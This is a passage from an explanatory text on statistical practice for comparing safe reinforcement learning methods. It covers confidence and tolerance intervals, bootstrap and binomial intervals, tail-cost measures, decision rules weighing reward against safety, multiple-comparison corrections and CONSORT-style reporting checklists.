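If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. The standard error and the width of the confidence interval shrink towards zero as researchers add runs. The standard deviation describes how much the method's results vary between runs, so adding runs makes the estimate of it more accurate but does not shrink it towards zero.

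Readers often mistake a band of one standard error for a confidence interval. If scores are normally distributed, such a band contains the true mean only 66 per cent of the time with ten runs and 58 per cent with three. (The t distribution gives 66 per cent for ten runs, not the 50 per cent that Patterson and colleagues report.) A paper should therefore state what its bands show and how many runs it used.

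A user cannot tell from any of these numbers what range of results to expect from a single new run. Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval for that purpose. It contains, with a stated confidence, the results of at least a stated share of all the runs a method could produce. A simple version spans the lowest to the highest result observed. With ten runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that this range covers at least 61 per cent of the method's runs. Covering at least 90 per cent with the same confidence takes 46 runs.

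### The t interval

The usual interval for a mean is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the n runs. For a 95 per cent interval, the multiplier t is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten. For A's cost, s is 17.4 and the half-width is 2.26 × 17.4/√10 = 12.5, so the interval is 11.5 to 36.5. For B, s is only 1.1 and the interval is 22.3 to 23.9. B's true mean is therefore very likely below the limit of 25, while A's could be well above it.

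The formula assumes either that the scores are roughly normally distributed or that there are enough runs for their mean to be. A's costs are far from normal, with eight runs between 12 and 20 and the other two at 41 and 68. As a result, the interval's lower limit is 11.5, which is not a plausible mean because all of A's runs had higher costs.

A more serious problem is that a sample may happen to contain no bad runs, as with the small pilots described earlier. A's eight safe runs alone would give an interval of 14.1 to 18.6, with no sign that bad runs were missing.

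Patterson and colleagues show the same problem with the algorithm DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. About 5 per cent of runs end with very low scores, so a sample of ten runs has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. They drew such a sample and calculated several intervals from it. Four of the intervals missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs.

An interval based on Bernstein's inequality, which makes very few assumptions about the scores, did contain it. But that interval covered most of the possible range, and distinguishing DQN from another algorithm with it took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the percentile bootstrap. No formula can recover information about failures that the sample doesn't contain, but about 20 runs were enough to show how much DQN's results varied.

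### Welch's interval for a difference

To compare two methods, researchers need an interval for the difference between their means. In Welch's version, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

and the multiplier t depends on the degrees of freedom, ν, which Welch's method approximates as

ν = SE⁴ / [ (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ]

A's mean reward is 32.0 with a standard deviation of 3.6, and B's is 27.6 with a standard deviation of 1.3. The difference is 4.4, with a standard error of 1.20, 11.2 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.20. Its interval is therefore about 1.8 to 7.0, so A probably earns more reward. The difference in mean cost is 0.9, with an interval from −11.6 to 13.4. Nearly all of the uncertainty about cost comes from A's two unsafe runs.

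Many readers instead check whether the two methods' separate intervals overlap. The methods almost certainly differ if the intervals don't overlap, but the difference can be significant even when they do, because the standard error of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. Patterson and colleagues prefer an interval for the difference to a significance test alone, because the interval also shows how large the difference might be.

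### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the assumption of normal scores with repeated resampling. For A's mean cost, the steps are:

1. Draw ten costs at random from A's ten, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of the ten costs drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the means.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5 per cent and the highest 2.5 per cent.

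The bootstrap interval is about 15.8 to 35.5. It extends further above the mean than below it, as it should for costs that are usually low and occasionally very high. Its lower limit is also more plausible than the t interval's 11.5. For B, the bootstrap interval is about 22.4 to 23.7.

The bootstrap assumes that the observed runs represent the method's whole distribution. But five different scores allow only 126 different resamples, and none can contain a score outside the observed range. With three runs, the 95 per cent percentile interval for a mean extends from the lowest score to the highest.

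Patterson and colleagues would use the bootstrap by default and the t interval when the scores look normal. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap below 50 runs (see the section on run numbers). For a mean from five to ten runs on one task, the t interval seems the better choice because it is wider, and plotting every run beside it lets readers see any skew or failures. A researcher who prefers the bootstrap should resample whole runs, not single episodes.

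### Intervals for the safe-run share

A share of safe runs needs a different calculation, because each run is recorded only as safe or unsafe. The usual textbook formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of safe runs and n is the number of runs. For A's 8 safe runs out of 10, it gives 55 to 105 per cent, although a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. For B's 10 out of 10, it gives 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that ten runs are enough to prove B can never fail.

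The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this by including the true shares that are compatible with the result. Its lower limit for A is the share at which 8 or more safe runs would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper limit is the share at which 8 or fewer would occur that often. The interval is 44 to 97 per cent for A and 69 to 100 per cent for B. Five safe runs out of five would give 48 to 100 per cent.

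The exact interval assumes only that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of being safe. It contains the true share at least 95 per cent of the time at any sample size, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval, which *Temporal-Causal Inference* uses for its counts of runs, is narrower but can contain the true share slightly less than 95 per cent of the time. The Wilson interval is 49 to 94 per cent for A and 72 to 100 per cent for B.

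Newcombe's method uses the two Wilson intervals to calculate an interval for θ, the difference between the two shares. B's share is 20 points higher than A's. The distance from B's share down to its lower limit is 28 points, and the distance from A's share up to its upper limit is 14 points. The square root of the sum of their squares is 31, so the lower limit of θ is 20 − 31 = −11 points. The same calculation with the opposite limits gives an upper limit of 51 points. The results from ten runs per method are therefore compatible with B producing safe policies far more often than A, and also with A being slightly better.

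### Combining results from many tasks

Much of current practice comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). It examined how reliable published rankings were on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows an agent only two to three hours of play per game. Most papers using the benchmark relied on three or five training runs per game and reported the median score across games.

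Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, 13,000 training runs in all, and tested every policy on 100 episodes. They put the scores from all games on a common scale, with 0 for random play and 1 for an average human. They then drew smaller sets of runs from the 100, many thousands of times, to see how much the medians of small studies would vary.

The medians varied so much that a precise estimate took 50 to 100 runs. Small samples also biased the median. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 by 0.03, about a third of SPR's average improvement over a competitor. Another test compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores had been raised artificially. Reliably detecting a 25 per cent improvement from the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10 per cent improvement took 100.

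Most papers use scores from the end of training, but some use the highest score reached at any point, which makes results harder to compare. Agarwal and colleagues scored the algorithm DER by the more generous procedure used for its rival, CURL. DER then did far better than CURL's published result, although CURL had appeared to be the better algorithm.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends three tools, released in the software library rliable. One is the interquartile mean (IQM), which researchers calculate by pooling the scores from all runs and tasks, dropping the top and bottom quarters and averaging the rest. An ordinary mean can depend on a few games with extreme scores. For example, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. The median also ignores extreme scores, but it would not change if a method scored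 zero on nearly half of the tasks. The IQM would fall sharply in that case, and it has much narrower confidence intervals than the median.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each task separately, keeps the number of runs per task fixed, and then recalculates the IQM. They checked the procedure on 200 runs of DER. It worked well with ten runs per game, but with three its intervals were too narrow. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, so the check provides little evidence about ten runs on a single task, where they consider the bootstrap less useful. The interval also covers only the variation between runs, not how the ranking might change with a different set of tasks.

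The remaining tool is the performance profile, a curve that shows the share of runs scoring above each possible threshold τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (total number of runs)

Agarwal and colleagues use it for reward, but it also works for cost, where a lower curve is better. For the invented example, it gives:

| Cost threshold τ | A: runs above τ | B: runs above τ |
|---|---|---|
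| 15 | 70% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 100% |
| 23 | 20% | 50% |
| 25 (the limit) | 20% | 0% |
| 60 | 10% | 0% |

The curve's height at the cost limit is the share of unsafe runs. Further right, the curve shows how far those runs exceeded the limit. A reader who prefers a stricter or looser limit can read off the share of unsafe runs at that limit too.

When Agarwal and colleagues applied their tools to other benchmarks, many published improvements became doubtful. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, several algorithms published as improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent probability of beating the algorithm they were compared with on a randomly chosen game.

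### Why the interquartile mean fails for cost

Trimming is risky when the extreme runs are the ones that matter. With ten runs, the IQM drops the two lowest and the two highest costs, because common software rounds a quarter of ten down to two. This removes A's runs at 41 and 68 and leaves A with an IQM of 17.5, compared with 23.3 for B. By this measure, A looks considerably safer, although it produced both of the unsafe policies. A's IQM would be the same if those two policies had costs of 4,100 and 6,800.

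Readers can't see the problem from the two IQMs alone. A bootstrap interval would give them some sign of it, because nearly a third of the resamples contain three or more unsafe runs, which is too many for the trimming to remove.

Pooling tasks can hide even more failures. With eight tasks and ten runs on each, the IQM drops the 20 highest costs out of 80, so it could leave out every run on two tasks where a method failed disastrously.

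Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. It has a similar weakness because it ignores the size of each win or loss. A does well on this measure because its run has the lower cost in 80 of the 100 possible pairs. Their optimality gap suits safety much better. It measures how far scores fall short of a target on average and gives no credit for exceeding it. The average excess over the cost limit, described in the section on outcomes, applies the same idea to cost.

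Even for reward, Patterson and colleagues warn against choosing the IQM just because it needs fewer runs. In their experiments, a few DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately or to fly a spacecraft away from its landing site. Dropping those runs would hide DQN's shortcomings. They find the IQM most useful across collections of tasks where some are trivial and others nearly impossible, which they report was its original purpose. For a safe method, the IQM of reward can be informative if reported with the mean cost, the safe-run share and a measure of the worst runs.

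### Averaging the worst quarter of runs

The worst-quarter mean looks directly at the runs that the IQM discards on the high side. It is the average cost of the most costly 25 per cent of runs, or the conditional value at risk calculated over runs instead of episodes. With ten runs, this means the two worst runs plus half of the third:

worst-quarter mean for A = (68 + 41 + 0.5 × 20) / 2.5 = 47.6

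For B it is 24.0. This measure estimates a fixed property of the method, so unlike the cost of the worst run, it does not keep rising as researchers add runs.

With ten runs, the estimate is very imprecise. Rounding the worst quarter to two runs would give 54.5 for A, and rounding it to three would give 43.0. Without the run with a cost of 68, the worst-quarter mean of the remaining nine would be 29.2. A percentile bootstrap gives an interval of about 19 to 68. Its upper limit is unreliable because no resample can contain a cost higher than the worst one observed.

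A simple case shows how much luck is involved. Suppose that 10 per cent of a method's runs end with a cost of 100 and the rest with a cost of 20. The true worst-quarter mean is 52. A study with ten runs would get one of these results:

| Bad runs among the ten | Probability | Estimated worst-quarter mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 20 |
| 1 | 39% | 52 |
| 2 | 19% | 84 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 100 |

Over a third of such studies would find no sign of danger. With ten runs, tail measures are therefore better for describing the failures that occurred than for ranking methods, and a paper should list the worst costs individually. A study that uses the worst-quarter mean as its primary outcome needs many more runs, since even 40 runs put only ten in the worst quarter.

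### Pairing runs by seed

As the section on run numbers explained, pairing runs by seed can make a comparison more precise if the paired scores are correlated. The variance of the average difference over N pairs is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / N

where ρ is the correlation between paired scores. Researchers calculate the N differences and put an ordinary t interval around their mean. Patterson and colleagues did this with DQN and another algorithm, EQRC, on Mountain Car, where an agent has to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The two learning curves looked almost identical early in training, but a plot of the differences gave a clearer picture.

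Two agents run with the same seed do not always face the same conditions. Patterson and colleagues describe an example in which the agents' neural networks differ in size and the program uses one random number generator for everything. The larger network needs more random numbers for its starting weights, so the generator is in a different state in each run when the program generates the starting position. The agents therefore start in different places, even though both runs use seed 0.

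They recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, so that both methods face the same environmental randomness. This match may not last through training, because agents that finish their episodes at different times can use the environment's random numbers at different rates. Calculating each episode's environment seed from the run's seed and the episode number would keep the layouts matched. Even then, two agents that act differently soon collect different experience, and the correlation between their results may fade.

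Pairing runs by seed can widen the interval when the paired results are uncorrelated. On MetaDrive's medium level, both methods used the same five training seeds, but the correlation between their paired catastrophe rates is about zero. The paired interval for the change is −44 to +14 points, slightly wider than the unpaired −40 to +10, because pairing reduces the degrees of freedom and so makes the multiplier t larger. If both methods have the same spread, pairing narrows the expected interval only when the correlation is above roughly 0.3 with five runs per method, or 0.14 with ten. Researchers can estimate the correlation from tuning runs, and should decide whether to pair before they see the confirmatory results.

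*Temporal-Causal Inference* tested the policies from all 50 training runs of every method on the same 50 evaluation seeds. An unusually hard set of test episodes would then affect all the methods, so it is less likely to favour one of them. The intervals come from resampling the training runs, so they don't show how the results would change with a different set of test episodes.

Researchers also need to check which scenario an evaluation seed selects. MetaDrive divides the seed by the number of available scenarios and uses the remainder. Tetteh and Fleming had reserved seeds 10000 to 10019 for testing, but with the default of 100 scenarios these seeds selected scenarios 0 to 19, which were part of the training set. On these scenarios, both methods had catastrophes in about 40 per cent of episodes. A gap between the methods on the medium level appeared only after Tetteh and Fleming raised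 the number of scenarios to 10,000.

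## Deciding which method is better when reward and safety disagree

According to the intervals in the previous section, method A probably earns more reward than method B, but A's true mean cost could be well above the limit of 25. Choosing between them requires a rule for weighing reward against safety. Four reasonable rules give different answers for the same 20 runs:

| Decision rule | Clinical counterpart | Result |
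|---|---|---|
| Highest mean reward among methods with a mean cost within the limit | Choosing the most effective dose with a tolerable rate of side effects | A wins |
| Safety first: show that mean cost is within the limit, then test reward | Testing a safety outcome before an effectiveness outcome | B wins |
| Compare the shares of safe runs | Comparing the shares of patients without a serious complication | Undecided |
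| Win ratio: compare pairs of runs on safety, then on reward | Comparing pairs of patients on survival, then on lesser outcomes | A leads |

Researchers therefore need to name their rule in the registered plan, or they can pick whichever one favours their method.

### Highest reward within the limit

Most benchmark tables, including the one in CRAX, rank methods by mean reward after excluding any whose mean cost is over the limit. A and B both have a mean cost under the limit of 25, so A ranks above B because its mean reward is 32.0 against B's 27.6. This rule assumes that differences in cost below the limit don't matter, that any mean cost above it disqualifies a method, and that cautious runs can make up for dangerous ones.

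It also doesn't account for uncertainty. A's mean cost is only one unit below the limit, with a standard error of 5.5. Even if A's true mean cost were 24.0, the average of ten new runs would exceed 25 about 40% of the time, and B would then win.

### Safety first, in a fixed order

A stricter rule requires evidence that a method's true mean cost is under the limit. Researchers calculate a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound and check that it is below the limit. This bound is the upper end of a t interval with the whole 5 per cent error on that side, so t is 1.83 for ten runs instead of 2.26. The bound is 34.1 for A and 23.7 for B, so only B passes. B therefore wins without a reward test, even though A's reward is probably higher.

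Because the order is fixed, researchers can run each test at the full 5 per cent level. Suppose they want to claim that B meets the limit and that it earns more reward than an older method. They test reward only if B passes the safety test. If B's true mean cost is at or above the limit, they can make a false claim only if B passes the safety test by mistake, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. If B's true mean cost is under the limit, the only possible false claim is about reward, and its probability is also at most 5 per cent. If they tested reward regardless of the safety result, the probability of at least one false claim could be nearly 10 per cent.

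This argument covers one method. If we test both A and B for safety, each test should use 2.5 per cent. The bounds then rise to 36.5 and 23.9, but the result is the same.

The guarantee also depends on the bound being accurate, which is doubtful when a few runs go badly wrong. In the previous section's example, where one run in ten had a cost of 100 and the rest 20, the true mean is 28, so the method should fail, but it would pass easily in the 35 per cent of ten-run studies that include no bad run. An exact test of the share of unsafe runs is more reliable but needs many more runs.

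Under this rule, no amount of reward can make up for missing evidence of safety. That seems right for a robot that works near people. For a simulated game, it may reject a useful method just because the method was tested with too few runs.

### Non-inferiority margins

The safety test above compares each method with a fixed limit. Researchers may instead want to show that a new method is not much worse than an established one. The standard design for this in medicine is the non-inferiority trial. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that such a trial sets a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness that would be acceptable in return for other benefits, such as better safety or lower cost. Researchers must justify the margin and set it while planning the trial. They can claim non-inferiority only if the confidence interval excludes any loss larger than the margin.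 *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* adds that papers must state whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

In safe reinforcement learning, the non-inferiority margin can apply to reward or cost. Suppose a user would accept up to 3 extra units of cost in return for A's higher reward. A's mean cost is 0.9 above B's, with an interval from 11.6 lower to 13.4 higher. The difference is not significant, but A's cost could be 13.4 higher, far more than the margin, so A has not been shown to be non-inferior on cost. If B's users would give up at most 10 per cent of A's reward, or 3.2 points, B has not been shown to be non-inferior on reward either, because it earns 4.4 points less, with an interval of 1.8 to 7.0 that extends beyond the margin.

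"No significant difference in cost" therefore doesn't mean that two methods are equally safe. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the same warning about drug trials.

Daneshmand and colleagues handled this carefully when they compared their method with the older constrained policy optimization (CPO) on the Ant robot. Their method averaged 866 falls during training and CPO averaged 838, a difference they described as within seed noise. They claimed only that their method earned 2.3 times as much reward. Their published standard deviations give an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference, from 490 fewer falls with their method to 550 more. To claim that the methods fall equally often, they would have needed far more than ten runs of each.

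Choosing the margin is difficult even in medicine. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* reports that there is no consensus on how to do it. Regulators do recommend starting from past evidence of how well the established drug works, mainly from comparisons with placebo. A common approach is to let the new drug lose at most half of that benefit.

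This approach works badly for cost limits. On the easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal, unconstrained PPO had a mean cost of 100.4 and PPO-Lagrangian had 24.9. Giving up half of this reduction would allow a cost of about 63, two and a half times the limit. A margin for safety should depend on how much extra harm the user could accept.

Narrow margins also require many runs. If both methods have a true probability of a safe run of 95 per cent, ruling out a 10-point disadvantage with 80 per cent power takes about 75 runs per method, and ruling out a 5-point disadvantage takes about 300.

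### Comparing safe-run shares

Eight of A's ten runs were safe, compared with all ten of B's. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.47, so the comparison is undecided. This rule treats every unsafe run as equally bad and gives no weight to reward.

If reward decides whenever the safety difference is not significant, safety matters less in smaller studies. Suppose one method is safe in 80 per cent of runs and another in 95 per cent. With ten runs each, Fisher's test will find a significant difference only about 2 per cent of the time, so reward would decide almost every comparison. A non-inferiority test avoids this because a small study gives a wide interval and usually fails to show non-inferiority.

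### The win ratio

Many heart trials combine deaths and hospital admissions into one outcome and analyse only each patient's first event. This can miss the more serious event, because a patient may be admitted first and die later. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) describes PARTNER, a trial of a new way to replace a heart valve. Of the 144 deaths, 61 followed a return to hospital, so an analysis of first events would have missed them.

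The win ratio ranks the outcomes by importance instead. Researchers compare every patient on the new treatment with every patient in the control group. If one patient died first, the other wins. If death doesn't decide it, the patient who stayed out of hospital longer wins. If neither outcome decides it, the pair is tied. The win ratio is the new treatment's wins divided by its losses. It was 1.87 in PARTNER, so patients with the new valve won 65 per cent of the pairs that were not tied.

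*The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) described an earlier version that paired patients with similar risks and compared all pairs only when matching was impractical. Training runs have no risk profile before they start, so comparing all pairs suits them better.

For A and B, a safe run beats an unsafe one, and the higher reward wins if both are safe. The plan also has to say what happens when both are unsafe, but no such pair occurs here. The 100 pairs divide as follows:

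| Decided by | A wins | A loses | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0 | 20 | – |
| Reward, when both runs are safe | 71 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 71 | 23 | 6 |

The win ratio is 71/23, or 3.1 in A's favour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each run appears in ten pairs and so the pairs are not independent. A rank test that ranks all 20 runs by the same priorities gives a p-value of about 0.07.

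A wins even though safety comes first, because 80 of the 100 pairs contain two safe runs and reward then decides. Suppose B is always safe, while a proportion q of A's runs are unsafe and the others always earn slightly more reward than B's. The win ratio is then

(1 − q)/q

which is above 1 whenever q is less than one half. A method that is unsafe in 40 per cent of its runs would beat a method that never fails, with a win ratio of 1.5. The win ratio therefore puts safety first within each pair but not in the overall result.

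The same thing can happen in medicine. In EMPULSE, a trial of a heart failure drug, 69.5 per cent of patient pairs were tied on deaths and heart failure events, so a symptom questionnaire contributed most to the positive result. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) objects that the win ratio ignores ties and gives every level of the hierarchy equal weight.

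Pocock and colleagues recommend also reporting the win difference, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, with ties counted in the total. They find it useful to break this down by outcome. A's win difference is 48 points, made up of −20 on safety and +68 on reward. With both numbers, a reader can judge whether the reward is worth the extra failures.

Researchers can also require a minimum lead in reward, so that trivial differences count as ties. If a run must lead by at least 3 points to win, A has 47 wins, 20 losses and 33 ties, and its win ratio falls to 2.4.

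### Many methods and many tasks

CRAX compares eight methods on eight tasks at each level of difficulty. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so testing every pair on every task for both reward and cost takes 28 × 8 × 2 = 448 tests. Even if the methods did not differ, about 22 tests would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The tests are not independent because each method appears in seven pairs, but this does not change the expected number of false positives.

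The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of even one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 448 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/448, or about 0.0001. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with 80 per cent power would then take about 45 runs per method, instead of 16 at a threshold of 0.05. With eight runs per method, a permutation test cannot reach the corrected threshold, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

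The Holm procedure offers the same protection but can find more differences. Researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, then compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. AdaStop's step-down procedure, described in the section on adding runs in stages, works similarly.

False discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false positives among the differences that researchers claim. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, researchers rank the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/m, and claim the differences ranked 1 to i.

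Suppose researchers test a new method against five others. The table compares the thresholds, with an asterisk where they can claim a difference:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010* | 0.010* | 0.010* |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125* | 0.020* |
| 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030* |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040* |
| 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm suits a short list of registered claims where one false claim would be serious. Bonferroni is less powerful, but it is easy to use when planning the number of runs or calculating intervals. With five comparisons, for example, each interval needs a confidence level of 99 per cent.

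False discovery control is better for exploring a large table to find differences worth testing on fresh seeds. It is a poor basis for a safety claim because it limits only the expected proportion of false claims, so it can let a false one through when many others are true. Adding easy comparisons that are certain to succeed also loosens the threshold for the doubtful ones.

When researchers are checking whether a new method is more dangerous than an old one, correcting for multiple comparisons makes real harm easier to miss because it sets a stricter threshold for significance. They should also report signs of harm with uncorrected confidence intervals, even if the difference is not significant after correction.

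A claim that requires every test to succeed, such as "B is safer than A on all eight tasks", needs no correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, B is not safer on at least one task, and the test on that task has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. However, the power to support the claim can be low. If B is safer on all eight tasks and each test has 80 per cent power, all eight will succeed only 17 per cent of the time, assuming the tests are independent.

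Patterson and colleagues recommend fewer comparisons. Researchers can compare a new method only with others of the same type, or add a new component to two existing methods and compare each with its original version. Comparing one new method with seven others on eight tasks and two outcomes takes 112 tests, while comparing every pair of the eight methods takes 448. Comparing the new method with one named rival on one primary outcome takes only eight.

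### What CRAX's summary table counts

Tomilin and colleagues summarise their results by counting wins instead of using significance tests. A method wins when it has the highest mean reward among the methods with a mean cost below 25. The table also gives Safe%, described in the section on outcomes and calculated here over all 24 combinations of task and level.

These counts depend heavily on small differences in cost. The columns for a limit of 27 below, recalculated from the published means, show the counts if a method may exceed its target by up to two units.

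| Method | Wins, limit 25 | Wins, limit 27 | Safe, limit 25 | Safe, limit 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 2 | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 | 96% | 100% |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 7 | 71% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 6 | 83% | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 5 | 58% | 88% |

CRPO changes most. It improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and otherwise reduces cost. It failed on ten combinations, but on seven of them its mean cost was between 25.0 and 26.3. Each of those seven counts as one failure, as does PPOCost's mean cost of 418 on the hardest version of Point Push.

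Counting wins also ignores the margin of victory. PPO-Lagrangian beat PPO-PID by about 1 per cent in both of its wins, which is too little to separate them with ten runs each. Without PPO-Lagrangian in the comparison, PPO-PID would have had three wins instead of one. P3O gets a full win on the hardest version of Spider Lift for a reward of only 0.1.

Unconstrained PPO has two wins, as many as PPO-Lagrangian, although it isn't trained to be safe. It won on Humanoid Height at Level 1 and Walker Pathway at Level 2, where the limit does not restrict it (see the section on outcomes). One solution is to leave such tasks out of the count. Another is to use PPO only as a reference, which would give the win on Humanoid Height to PPO-Sauté and the win on Walker Pathway to P3O.

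The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. Seven of P3O's eight wins came on walking and running tasks, which make up half of the benchmark. All six of FOCOPS's wins came on tasks where a robot navigates an arena or an arm reaches for a target. A benchmark with more navigation tasks could easily have put FOCOPS first. For this reason, Patterson and colleagues doubt that one can infer much about performance elsewhere from rankings on a few tasks.

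### Averaging over tasks

Averages keep the size of each difference, but reward scales differ between tasks. At Level 1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 8,974 on Walker Pathway and 15.5 on Spider Lift. PPO-Lagrangian's plain average over the eight tasks is 1,810, and Walker Pathway accounts for 62 per cent of it. FOCOPS averages 501, although it earned more than PPO-Lagrangian on three tasks.

Dividing each reward by unconstrained PPO's reward on the same task makes rewards more comparable across tasks. The table shows the results for Level 1, calculated from the published means, alongside each method's average excess over the cost limit.

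| Method | Reward as a share of PPO's | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 190 |
| PPO-Sauté | 0.83 | 99 |
| P3O | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| PPO-PID | 0.62 | 0 |
| PPOCost | 0.61 | 16 |
| CRPO | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| FOCOPS | 0.51 | 1.0 |

These averages also have weaknesses. If PPO is poorly tuned on a task, every other method looks better on that task. One task can still dominate the cost column, and Humanoid Velocity alone accounts for about three quarters of PPO's excess. The published means also hide single unsafe runs, so the true average excess is probably higher. A paper can average reward in this way, but it should show cost separately for each task, because a safe result on one task does not make up for an unsafe one on another.

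### Plotting reward against cost

Researchers can plot each method's reward against its cost instead of ranking the methods. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. In the Level 1 averages, PPO-Lagrangian dominates PPOCost, CRPO and FOCOPS. None of the other five methods dominates another, so choosing among them depends on how much excess cost a user would accept for more reward.

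A separate plot for each task is more informative than an average over all tasks, which hides results such as FOCOPS's win on Point Push, where it earned more than twice PPO-Lagrangian's reward. Each plot also needs intervals on both axes, because one mean can appear to dominate another by chance.

Showing every run as a faint dot also helps. For A and B, eight of A's runs would be well to the left of the limit and two far to the right. B's runs would form a tight group just left of the limit, mostly lower than A's. A reader could see at once why A has the higher reward and why its mean cost is so uncertain.

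For a range of reward thresholds, Daneshmand and colleagues plot how many falls each method had before reaching the threshold and how many of its runs succeeded. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian does better than their method at the lowest threshold. All ten PPO-Lagrangian runs succeeded, after about one fall, while nine of ten runs of their method succeeded, after about eight falls. From a somewhat higher threshold upwards, no method had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than theirs. Results at a single threshold would not have shown this change.

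A single point per method can also make it hard to tell a weak method from a cautious one. Tomilin and colleagues tested SACLag, a version of SAC with a changing penalty on cost. On Point Goal, it earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, but its cost was only 5.4 against a limit of 25, so it might have earned more if it had used the rest of that limit. Training each method with several cost limits and joining its points into a curve would help to show whether it is weak or cautious. If one method's curve is higher at every cost, that method is better whatever limit the user chooses. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the limit. Using three limits takes three times as many runs as using one.

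## Writing the report and judging someone else's

Readers can only check a comparison if the report describes it fully. Medical journals have addressed this problem since 1996 with CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) developed the current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, together with SPIRIT, the checklist for trial protocols. CONSORT 2025 has a flow diagram and 30 items, most of which guard against a particular way a report can mislead.

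| What the report must give | What this guards against |
|---|---|
| Registration, protocol and analysis plan | Changing the main outcome after seeing the results |
| Changes made after the trial began | Presenting a late decision as a planned one |
| Reason for the sample size, and any interim looks | Stopping when the results happen to look good |
| How the trial assigned patients to treatments | Steering healthier patients into one group |
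| Who knew which treatment each patient received | Letting expectations affect care or measurement |
| Who is in each analysis, and how it treats missing data | Dropping inconvenient patients |
| The size and precision of every planned effect | Reporting only p-values, or only the outcomes that succeeded |
| Harms in each group | Describing the benefits alone |
| Access to data and code | Errors that nobody else can find |

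Trials often measure harms less carefully than benefits, so CONSORT has an extension for harms. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) updated it in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement*, modifying 13 items of the main checklist and adding three. Researchers have to explain how they defined each harm, how long they watched for it, and whether they asked every patient about it or relied on patients to mention it. They also have to report how many patients in each group were harmed, which a phrase like "well tolerated" leaves out.

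Cost in safe reinforcement learning corresponds to harm in a clinical trial. A simulator records cost at every step, so researchers don't have to rely on volunteers to report it, but they can still choose which costs to publish.

### A reporting list for safe reinforcement learning

The table adapts the checklist to an invented study that compares a new method, B, with an existing one, A.

| Item | Good wording | Bad wording |
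|---|---|---|
| Registration and departures | "We registered the plan on 3 March, before any confirmatory run. We later made one change, from 128 to 1,280 evaluation episodes, after checking the tuning runs." | "We pre-registered our hypotheses." |
| Run counts | "We trained each method 90 times, on seeds drawn after registration." | "We average over several seeds." |
| Tuning budget | "We tried 20 settings per method, with three runs each, on separate seeds." | "We used standard settings for the baselines." |
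| Exclusions | "All 180 runs count. Two of B's overflowed and count as not safe. We repeated three runs on the same seeds after power cuts." | "We omit runs that did not converge." |
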